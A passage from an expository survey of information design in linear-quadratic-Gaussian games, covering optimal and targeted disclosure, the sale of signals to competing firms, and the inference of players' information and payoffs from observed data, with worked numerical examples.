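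Ui's 2020 paper, an earlier version of Miyashita and Ui's paper on information design, applied the method to games with private signals. It gives a complete answer for symmetric games with a common state, in terms of Ui and Yoshizawa's p and q. Here p is the weight that the goal puts on the variation specific to each player, and q is the weight it puts on the variation they share. In a large population, Ui's answer is as follows.

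| Condition on the goal | Best signals |
|---|---|
| q > 0 and (1 − r)p/q at most 2 | Tell everyone θ |
| p > 0 and (1 − r)p above 2q | Tell players part of the truth |
| Neither p nor q is positive | Tell nobody anything |

The beauty contest always belongs in the first row, since (1 − r)p/q equals 1 + r in that game. A slightly better public signal can do harm there, but revealing the state exactly is best. The firms in the example have p = q and 1 − r = 4, which puts them in the second row. People who contribute to a public good and are uncertain only about their costs belong in the third row, since better information lowers their welfare.

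### A test for the best signals

The 2025 version of *LQG Information Design* by Miyashita and Ui treats the general case, with several states and any finite number of non-identical players. In this setting, if the state is normally distributed, a designer with a quadratic goal can do as well with normal signals as with any others.

The paper also gives a test that shows whether a proposed set of signals is the best possible, and the test can be done by hand for the firms in the example. Obedience implies that a_i(θ − 3A − a_i) has expected value zero, whatever the firms' signals are. Adding any multiple of it to a firm's profit therefore leaves expected profit unchanged. Taking half of it gives

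½a_i² + ½a_i(θ − 3A − a_i) = ½a_iθ − (3/2)a_iA,

in which the squares of individual outputs have cancelled. Averaged over all firms, this is ½θA − (3/2)A². For a given θ it is largest at A = θ/6, where it equals θ²/24. No signals of any kind, normal or not, can therefore bring expected profit above 1/24. Signals that make average output exactly θ/6 reach this limit, and the independent noisy signals do so, since each firm then produces s_i/6 and the noise averages out.

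With different players, each has its own multiplier in place of the one half used here. Miyashita and Ui prove that normal signals are optimal exactly when, for some admissible choice of multipliers, the actions and the state satisfy a linear equation without any error term:

M(a − ā) = N(θ − θ̄).

Here a and θ are lists of the actions and states, bars denote means, and the matrices M and N come from the payoffs, the designer's goal and the multipliers. The multipliers are admissible if no choice of actions could make the adjusted goal arbitrarily large. In the example, the equation is A = θ/6.

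If M in the equation has an inverse, the state determines every action, so the best signals contain no noise. If the state can be recovered from the right-hand side, anyone who saw all the actions could work out the state. Miyashita and Ui prove that the state can always be recovered in this way when the designer maximises the players' total payoff and the other players' actions affect each player's payoff only through terms multiplied by that player's own action. The players then know the whole state between them, even if none knows it individually. In the example, an outsider who observed average output would know θ exactly, while each firm can remove only a third of its uncertainty.

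### Who should know what in a network

How much each player should learn depends on who interacts with whom. Suppose player i's payoff is a_i(θ + βΣa_j) − ½a_i², where the sum runs over player i's neighbours and β is the interaction coefficient for each of them. Expected welfare is again half the sum of the variances of all players' actions. Miyashita and Ui study networks in which all players have interchangeable positions, such as a ring or a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else. In these networks, full disclosure is best when actions are complements or sufficiently weak substitutes.

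In a fully linked group of n players, the limit is β = −1/(n + 1), which is also the limit for complete pooling to be profitable among Raith's firms with a common state. In a ring with an even number of players, the limit is β = −1/6.

With four players and a total effect of −0.6 from each player's neighbours, β is −0.2 in the fully linked group. This is exactly at the limit, so everybody should learn θ. In the ring β is −0.3, and each player's signal should remove only a third of the variance of θ. The best signals there are θ + ε for players 1 and 3 and θ − ε for players 2 and 4, where ε has variance 2.

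| What the players in the ring learn | Average variance of actions |
|---|---|
| Everyone learns θ | 0.391 |
| Players 1 and 3 learn θ, players 2 and 4 learn nothing | 0.500 |
| Neighbours receive θ with opposite errors | 0.521 |

The last arrangement works because neighbours never share an error. When player 1 does too much, players 2 and 4 do too little. A fully linked group of four cannot be divided this way, because any split into two groups would put neighbours in the same group. Miyashita and Ui relate this to the chromatic number of a network, the smallest number of colours needed to give every player a different colour from all neighbours. It is two for the ring and four for the fully linked group.

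In a star network, one central player interacts with all the others, so positions are not interchangeable. Full disclosure is best when substitution is weak or strong, but not in between. Miyashita and Ui suggest that under strong substitution, the central player moves against θ while the others move with it, so their actions differ even when they all receive the same signal.

If players have different states, the best signals combine the states without adding noise. Suppose two firms have the best responses a_i = E_i[θ_i] − 0.5E_i[a_j], and θ_1 and θ_2 are independent with variance 1. Each firm's output has a variance of 1 if it knows only its own state and 2.22 if both firms know both states, which is why Raith found that such firms should pool their information. The designer can raise the variance to at most 2.39, by telling firm 1 only the value of θ_1 − 0.68θ_2 and firm 2 only the value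 of θ_2 − 0.68θ_1. A firm that receives a high signal does not know whether its own demand is strong or its rival's is weak, and it expands more when its rival's demand is weak than it would if it knew both states. Miyashita and Ui show that with different states, full disclosure maximises welfare only if the players don't interact.

Designers may also want players to agree. Sezer, Khazaei and Eksin (2021), in *Maximizing Social Welfare and Agreement via Information Design in Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Games*, find that hiding information is optimal if the goal is to make actions conform. If the goal is a weighted mixture of welfare and agreement, they derive a range of weights for which full disclosure is the best public signal in games of substitutes. They find that full disclosure maximises welfare in several kinds of game, including games with a common state and games of substitutes. The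 ring shows that this cannot be true of every such game when the designer can send private signals.

### Telling a few players everything

Smolin and Yamashita (2026), in *Information Design in Smooth Games*, find the best signals by solving a different problem, in which a principal hires an agent who knows the state and controls every player's action. The agent receives the designer's payoff, adjusted by a contract. For each player, the contract takes the player's gain from slightly raising their action and multiplies it by a number that may depend on that action. The principal chooses the contract to minimize the agent's expected payoff.

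In an equilibrium, a player given any recommendation expects no gain from a small change in action, so the contract's adjustments average to zero. The agent could therefore imitate what the players do under any signals and earn as much as the designer does, so under every contract the agent earns at least as much as the designer can get from the best signals. If some signals lead the players to do what the agent would freely choose under some contract, the two values are equal, and the contract proves that those signals are the best possible.

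For the firms in the example, the contract leaves the agent with ½θA − (3/2)A², so it chooses A = θ/6 for each value of θ, whatever the distribution of θ. It also does not care which firms produce the output. Any signals that the firms would obey and that lead to an average output of θ/6 are optimal.

In the simplest such arrangement, which Smolin and Yamashita call targeted disclosure, a share f of the firms learn the exact value of θ and the others learn nothing. An informed firm produces θ/(1 + 3f), so average output is fθ/(1 + 3f), which equals θ/6 when f = 1/3. The variance of output is then 1/4 for the informed firms and zero for the rest, or 1/12 on average, as with the noisy signals. Noisy signals work only if θ is normal, because otherwise a firm's estimate is generally not linear in its signal, but informing a third of the firms is optimal whatever the distribution of θ.

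In the large-population form of the problem, whenever partial disclosure is best, the share to inform is

f = p/[(2 − r)p − 2q].

Miyashita and Ui had proved that, in large populations, targeted disclosure is optimal among all signals. Smolin and Yamashita prove the same result for finite groups when the ideal number of informed players is a whole number. Otherwise, rounding that number up is nearly optimal in a large group.

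One of their applications, in which investors crowd into the same project, is mathematically the same as Clarke's market with identical goods and constant unit costs. The ideal number of informed players is one, regardless of how many players there are. With n firms and Var(θ) = 1, industry profit from responding to demand is n/(n + 1)² if all of them know θ and 1/4 if only one does. For ten firms, these profits are 0.083 and 0.25. The informed firm responds to news about demand as a monopolist would, although average output stays at its competitive level.

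This arrangement is bad for buyers. With two firms, the consumer surplus from responding to demand falls from 0.222 when both know θ to 0.125 when only one does, and total surplus falls from 0.444 to 0.375. Smolin and Yamashita note that exclusive disclosure resembles a form of collusion in which one firm acts as the monopolist, and that trade associations may manage information even though they may not fix output. Regulators who followed Clarke's advice to be suspicious of firms that pool their forecasts would miss this arrangement, because the association withholds the information from most of its members.

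If θ is normal, two firms can reach the same joint profit with signals θ + ε and θ − ε, where ε also has variance 1. Each firm produces a quarter of its signal, so total output is θ/2, the monopoly response. Independent errors would make total output noisy, which the agent in the contracting problem would never choose. Smolin and Yamashita prove that, with finitely many players, noise that can lead to any combination of actions in every state is optimal only when signals make no difference to the designer. In a large population, independent errors average out.

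The same method applies to goals other than profit. If each person predicts θ as accurately as possible and the designer wants the predictions to differ as much as possible, then r and q are zero, so f is one half. Polarisation is greatest when half the population knows θ and the other half knows nothing about it.

### Selling signals to competitors

A designer may also want to earn money from its information. In the large market of the example, a firm that buys the exact value of θ when a share f of firms has it earns an extra

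½/(1 + 3f)²,

while a firm that does not buy gets only the constant part of profit. The information is worth 1/2 to a lone buyer and 1/32 to each firm when everyone has it. If the seller charges 1/8, firms keep buying until a third of them are informed, because at that point the information is worth exactly 1/8. The seller then earns 1/24 per firm in the market, which is the largest industry profit that any signals can produce. The seller and the trade association would therefore choose the same signals, but the seller keeps the entire gain.

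When two Cournot firms sell identical goods, knowing θ is worth 1/4 to a firm if only that firm knows it, and 1/9 to each firm if both do, or 2/9 in total. The seller therefore earns more by selling to only one firm. When buyers' actions are strategic complements, the multiple equilibria in Hellwig and Veldkamp mean that the seller risks selling nothing, even at a price that everyone would pay if the others did.

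An online platform may design signals for both sides of its market. Smolin and Yamashita consider two price-setting firms with separate demand shocks and a platform that knows both shocks and aims to maximize a weighted average of consumer and producer surplus. The platform's best policy recommends to each firm a price that combines the two shocks. When the weight on consumers passes a critical value, the volatility and correlation of the recommended prices jump, so a small change in a platform's aims could cause a sudden change in market prices.

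### What the results assume

The calculations above assume that the designer keeps its promise after it has seen the state. In the example, competition makes the firms produce more than is best for them jointly. If everyone knew θ, average output would be θ/4, but the industry would earn most at θ/7. After seeing any positive θ, the association would therefore like all its members to believe that demand is weaker than it is. Members who expected this would discount its reports.

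Tamura defends the assumption for cases where outsiders can later check the designer's information, such as survey data or experts' reports, because a designer caught lying would lose its reputation or risk legal action. Tamura adds that weighted sums of the state are easy to compare with the underlying data. Privately added noise is harder to audit, which is a practical argument for targeted disclosure.

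Targeted disclosure has the drawback of treating identical firms unequally. In the example, each informed firm gains 1/8 and the others gain nothing, whereas full disclosure would give every firm 1/32. Smolin and Yamashita suggest choosing the informed players at random. The informed firms have no reason to share what they learn, since quantity-setting firms lose when their rivals learn about common demand.

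The designer must also know the payoffs. Suppose the designer believes r is −3 when it is −1, and so informs a third of the firms. The variance of output is then 0.188, compared with 0.250 if the designer had informed everyone. The opposite mistake, informing everyone when r is −3, also loses a quarter of the attainable profit. Targeted disclosure does not depend on the distribution of θ, but the number of players to inform depends heavily on r.

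The quadratic goal also matters, because normal signals may not be best for a designer who wants to keep output from falling below some critical level and so also cares about the shape of the distribution. A designer who mainly wants firms to produce more gains nothing from signals, since they leave average output unchanged.

Miyashita and Ui consider the normality of the state the least important of their assumptions. If the state is not normal, the semidefinite program still gives an upper limit on what the designer can achieve. In large populations of identical players, targeted disclosure reaches that limit. It is an open question whether some signals always reach it when the number of players is finite.

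## Inferring signals from observed behaviour, 2013–2026

A designer who chooses signals has to know the players' payoffs. A tax authority or an economist usually observes what firms produced and how strong demand turned out to be, and wants to infer what the firms knew and how strongly they responded to one another. These are hard to separate, since a firm's output may follow demand closely either because the firm has a good forecast or because it follows other firms that have one.

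One dataset illustrates most of what follows. A large number of identical players have played the same game many times, and the state θ has variance 1. A player's action rises by 0.4 on average for each unit increase in θ. The residuals have variance 0.09, and the covariance between any two players' residuals is 0.03. The variance of an action is therefore 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, the covariance between two players' actions is 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19, and the covariance between an action and the state is 0.4.

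### Inferring payoffs

Bergemann and Morris asked in their 2013 paper what such data imply about the best response

a_i = wE_i[θ] + rE_i[A] + k,

where A is the average action, r is below 1 and w is the weight on the state (written s in the earlier account of their paper). Obedience requires that Var(a_i) = rCov(a_i, A) + wCov(a_i, θ), which here means

0.25 = 0.19r + 0.4w.

The mean action gives another equation, but that equation contains the unknown constant k, so the observer has only one equation for r and w. Each row of the table gives payoffs that satisfy this equation, along with the precisions of one private and one public signal that would produce exactly these data.

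| r | w | Rise in actions per unit of θ if everyone knew θ | Private precision | Public precision | Share of θ's variance that a player's signals remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.71 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| −0.5 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| −1 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The players in the top row want to move together, but their precise private signals keep their actions apart. Those in the bottom row want to move apart, but a precise public signal keeps their actions together. Data on actions and the state alone cannot distinguish the two groups. For any r below 1, however, w is above 0.15. Bergemann and Morris prove more generally that, without assumptions about the signals, such data reveal the sign of w but not whether actions are complements or substitutes.

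If the players ignored one another (r = 0), a regression of actions on the state would give a slope of 0.4, although w is 0.63, because people with noisy signals respond cautiously. Economists call this attenuation bias, and dividing the variance of the action by its covariance with the state corrects it in this case. When r is unknown, the same division mixes the response to the state with the response to other players.

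Charles Manski showed in 1993 that data on groups generally cannot separate the influence of people's peers from other reasons why members of a group behave alike. He also found that this difficulty disappears if members behave alike only because they respond to each other's behaviour. In Manski's model everybody knows the relevant facts. Bergemann and Morris also assume that people's responses to each other are the only reason, but find that the difficulty returns when the observer doesn't know what the players know.

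### What knowledge of the signals adds

An observer who knows both precisions can recover r. As in Morris and Shin's game, the weight on the private signal is (1 − r)β/α times the weight on the public one, where β is the private precision and α the public one. The data reveal how much of the residual variance players share (0.03) and how much is their own (0.06). Combining the two gives

(1 − r)² = 2α/β

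for these data. If α is twice β, r must be −1. The method needs both signals, since without one of them there is no ratio to compare.

Partial knowledge of the players' information also limits the possible values of r. An observer who knows only that every player has a private signal with a precision of at least 1.5 can conclude that r is at least 0.33, because players with such good private information would act less alike than the observed players do unless they wanted to coordinate. An observer who instead knows that everyone sees a public signal with a precision of at least 1 can conclude that r is at most −0.53, because players would then act more alike than observed unless they wanted to act differently from one another. Bergemann and Morris prove that sufficiently precise knowledge of this kind always reveals the sign of r, unless r is zero or actions follow the state perfectly.

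These inferences assume that the players are in equilibrium, and laboratory results give reason for caution. In Cornand and Heinemann's experiment with r = 0.5, an economist who knew the signals exactly and assumed equilibrium would have inferred from the subjects' average weights that r was only about 0.3 in the first half and 0.2 in the second. Assuming equilibrium can therefore lead an economist to mistake people who stop reasoning early for people who care less about coordination.

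Some econometric tests assume that players' private signals are independent. If players' actions are still correlated after allowing for public facts, these tests treat the correlation as a sign that the game has several equilibria. Bergemann and Morris point out that unobserved correlation between the signals would produce the same pattern in a game with only one equilibrium, like the one here.

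### Reconstructing the signals

Miyashita studies the other half of the observer's problem, which is to recover the signals. His players may all differ in payoffs and information, and he relies on his theorem that almost every such game has exactly one linear equilibrium. He calls an information structure canonical if each player sees a single number,

s_i = h(i)θ + ε_i,

whose total variance is 1. The exposure h(i) is never negative, and the noise terms ε_i are independent of θ but may be correlated between players.

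Any outcome of a linear equilibrium under any normal signals can also arise under canonical signals. Each player's canonical signal is their action minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation, with the sign changed if the action falls when θ rises. A player who sees only this signal can work out the original action and, by obedience, wants to choose it. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2017), in *Information and Interaction*, had already found that one-dimensional signals can reproduce the means, variances and covariances of any equilibrium outcome.

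For example, the players in the bottom row of the table put a weight of 0.2 on each of their two signals. In general, let the weights on the private and public signals be b_x and b_y. The action, measured from its mean, is

a_i = (b_x + b_y)θ + b_xε_i + b_yη,

where the private error ε_i has variance 1/β and the public error η has variance 1/α. These errors are independent, so the variance of the action is

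D² = (b_x + b_y)² + b_x²/β + b_y²/α.

Dividing the action by D gives the canonical signal. Its exposure is (b_x + b_y)/D, its noise variance is (b_x²/β + b_y²/α)/D², and the covariance between two players' noise is (b_y²/α)/D². The two squares in the noise variance must be added for the total variance to be 1, but the June 2026 version of the paper prints the square of a sum. With the numbers above, the exposure is 0.8, the noise variance is 0.36 and the noise covariance is 0.12.

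An observer who has never heard of the private and public signals reaches the same three numbers from the data. Suppose the observer sees how a player's action is distributed at two values of the state, and that its mean is 9.8 when θ is −0.5 and 10.2 when θ is 0.5. The slope is 0.4. The variance of the action around either mean is 0.09, and with normal variables it is the same at every value of θ. The action's standard deviation is therefore √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, and

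- h = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8,
- the noise variance is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36,
- the noise covariance is 0.03/0.25 = 0.12.

The player's weight on this signal is 0.5, and no other canonical signals fit the data. The calculation uses neither r nor w, and amounts to regressing each player's action on the state and then rescaling. The observer needs to know only the difference between the two values of θ, except to recover the mean action, which requires the values themselves.

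The observer cannot fully infer the players' signals in two cases. If a player's action never varies, the observer learns nothing about that player's signal. If the action varies but its mean doesn't change with θ, the exposure is zero and the sign of the noise covariance remains ambiguous. This can happen when a player learns only the error in another player's signal and wants to match that player.

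### Forecasting behaviour after payoffs change

A tax authority wants to know firms' signals mainly to predict what the firms will do under a new policy. Extending the line it has observed can give the wrong prediction even if the policy only changes the state. In Miyashita's market, the price is θ − A and a firm's cost is ½a_i², so each firm's best response has r = −1 and w = 1. If the firms have the signals in the bottom row of the table, output rises by 0.36 for each unit of θ. Suppose the government then raises demand by one unit and announces it. Extending the line would give a rise of 0.36, but output rises by 0.5 because everyone knows about the change. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) makes the general point that extrapolation and equilibrium can give different predictions when a policy alters the relation between actions and the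 state.

The reconstructed signals may also fail, because they match the true ones only under the original payoffs. In this market the slope is 0.364, the residual variance 0.074 and the residual covariance 0.025. These are in the same proportions as the earlier data, so the canonical signals are the same. If the government then takes half of the price as a tax, r becomes −0.5 and w becomes 0.5. The forecast variance of a firm's output is 0.0840 with canonical signals, close to the 0.0828 with the firms' actual signals.

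A larger change in payoffs produces a larger error. If a new technology makes the firms' activities complements, with r = 0.5 and w = 0.5, the canonical signals predict a variance of 0.42, but the true variance is 0.60. Firms that want to move together shift weight from their private signals to the public one. A canonical signal has already combined the two in the proportions that suited the old game, so a firm that saw only that signal could not change the weights.

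### A lower limit on what players know

The reconstruction still sets a minimum for each player's information. A player's action depends only on that player's signals, so the signals must be at least as informative as the action. In the example, seeing the action removes 0.8² = 64% of the variance of θ, so the player's own signals must remove at least 64%. Miyashita shows that this minimum holds for any normal signals and any payoffs.

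The last column of the table shows how close the limit is to the true share for particular payoffs. The limit is exact at r = 0, where each player's action is its estimate of the state, scaled by w. At other values of r, players use their signals partly to predict one another, so their actions reveal less about θ than they know. If players have one private and one public signal, the true share for the same data would approach 73% as r approaches 1 and 84% as r goes to −∞. The limit is always exact for a player with a one-dimensional signal.

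The same reasoning gives a lower bound on how well players can predict each other. The correlation between two players' actions is 0.76, so each player must be able to explain at least 58% of the variance in another's action. This bound is less useful after a policy change because the other player's action will be different. It remains approximately valid for small changes, since the equilibrium varies continuously with the payoffs.

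### The excise tax

In the market with a tax, firms keep a share 1 − τ of the price, so r = −(1 − τ) and w = 1 − τ. If average demand is zero, so that only its fluctuations matter, a firm's expected profit is half the variance of its output, as in the trade association's market. Miyashita shows that expected tax revenue per firm is τ/(1 − τ) times the full variance.

Let R be the lowest share of the variance of θ that the firms' signals could remove, averaged over firms. Here R is 0.64. For identical firms with one signal each, the variance of output is

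w²h²/(1 − rλ)².

When r is negative, this is smallest if λ = 1, meaning that all firms see the same thing. Miyashita proves a version for firms with different signals, and it follows that profit and revenue are at least

½R(1 − τ)²/(2 − τ)² and Rτ(1 − τ)/(2 − τ)².

The printed profit formula omits the ½, which follows from the expression for profit. At a tax of one half, the authority can count on revenue of 0.071 and a profit of 0.036 per firm from fluctuations in demand. The actual figures with the private and public signals are 0.083 and 0.041.

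The data change the guaranteed revenue but not the tax rate that maximises it, which is two thirds for every R. If average demand is high, information matters less to the authority than these formulas imply, because a mean of μ adds τ(1 − τ)μ²/(2 − τ)² to revenue regardless of the signals. If μ is 5 and the tax is one half, this term is 2.78, while the part that depends on signals is at most 0.111.

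For complements, the corresponding lower bound on the variance of actions is w²R, which can be far below the true variance. When r = w = 0.5, the bound is 0.16 and the true variance is 0.60. The variance could equal the bound only if players' signals were uncorrelated, which is impossible if all of them are informative about the same θ and everyone responds to it in the same direction.

### Predicting without reconstructing

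Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022), in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, predict behaviour in a new game without reconstructing the players' information structure, which they consider too complex to identify because it includes all the players' higher-order expectations. They instead imagine that the players faced the old and new games at once, with the same signals, and that the observer saw only their choices in the old one. A player who learned both of its recommended actions should not want to change either. The predictions for the new game are the outcomes that meet this condition and match the observed data. If there are finitely many states, players and actions, the condition is a list of linear inequalities that a computer can solve.

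Bergemann and colleagues give the example of a worker who decides whether to take a job without being sure what it will pay. The observed correlation between employment and wages limits how much the worker can have known, and therefore how much the worker would gain or lose if wages changed. In another example, two firms decide whether to enter a market, and their observed choices limit what each can have known about the other's information. Bergemann and colleagues mention that Tibor Heumann analysed a related problem in 2019 for symmetric games with normal variables and linear best responses.

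If the firms are identical, the idea is easy to apply to the taxed market, where firm i produces â_i. Multiplying each of the two best-response equations by a_i and by â_i and taking averages gives four equations in the covariances of a_i, â_i and θ. The data fix some of these covariances, and the rest must not imply a negative variance for any weighted sum. For a tax of one half, the table compares the resulting range with the ranges obtained from less information.

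| What the authority uses | Variance of output under the tax |
|---|---|
| Payoffs only | 0 to 0.111 |
| Payoffs and the minimum R = 0.64 | 0.071 to 0.111 |
| Payoffs and all the covariances observed before the tax | 0.083 to 0.084 |

The canonical signals give the highest value in the last range, and the separate private and public signals give the lowest. With complements, the range is 0.42 to 0.60, and the canonical signals give the lowest value. A forecast based on a single reconstructed signal can therefore fall at an end of the range rather than near the middle.

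The minimum R leads to a much wider range because it uses only what the data imply about each firm's knowledge of θ. In its worst case, all firms see the same signal, which the data rule out because the firms did not all produce the same amount. However, the authority can compute R without knowing the payoffs under which it collected the data, and the firms may differ in their signals.

Both methods assume that the firms' signals stay the same when the tax changes. Bergemann and colleagues note that other researchers drop this assumption and allow any signals after the change, which corresponds to the first row. A higher tax might well lead firms to spend less on forecasts because the forecasts would be worth less to them, as Hellwig and Veldkamp's work on buying information would suggest.

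### The data an observer would need

Nobody can observe either of the two required conditional distributions in one year, because each firm chooses one output a year and all firms share one draw of the public error. Suppose an observer has two years of data on a very large number of firms, and θ differs by one unit between the years. The private errors cancel in the average, but the public errors don't. With the original data, the estimated slope would have a standard error of 0.24, against a true slope of 0.4.

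Over 50 years the standard error would fall to about 0.025. The estimate of the shared residual variance, 0.03, would still have an error of about a fifth, and the observer would have to assume that payoffs and forecasting methods had stayed the same throughout.

Miyashita suggests that rich data might come from markets with a few types of firm and very many firms of each type. Given the state, firms of the same type would receive independent signals from the same distribution, so one year's cross-section would show the whole distribution for that type. This makes two years enough. But it also assumes that firms of the same type share no errors, and the correlation between errors is much of what the observer hoped to find.

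The observer must also see the state, at least afterwards. In the market example, θ is the price before tax plus average output, so the authority can compute it only if it knows how steeply the price falls as output rises. The slope formula doesn't require the observer to know the payoffs, but measuring θ this way requires knowing part of them.

Related methods for choices among a few options require less from the data. Lorenzo Magnolfi and Camilla Roncoroni, and separately Vasilis Syrgkanis, Elie Tamer and Juba Ziani, use Bayes correlated equilibrium to estimate games without specifying what the players know. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) develops an empirical framework in which the economist knows only the minimum information players have. Searching through every richer information structure would be infeasible, so the paper replaces the search with a single equilibrium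 condition that gives the same set of possible payoffs. The framework makes no assumption about which equilibrium the players choose. Bergemann and colleagues also allow for data that omit the state, such as the winning bids in auctions.

Bergemann and Morris propose an application closer to the normal model. Patrick Bajari and colleagues had estimated how much stock analysts follow one another's recommendations, assuming that each analyst's private information mattered only to that analyst. Bergemann and Morris suggest treating the stock's actual performance as the common state and using it to infer the analysts' information. This would largely avoid the problem with yearly observations, because each stock provides a separate draw of θ and the same analysts cover many stocks. But recommendations usually fall into a few categories, such as "buy" and "sell", so numerical earnings forecasts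 would suit a linear model better.
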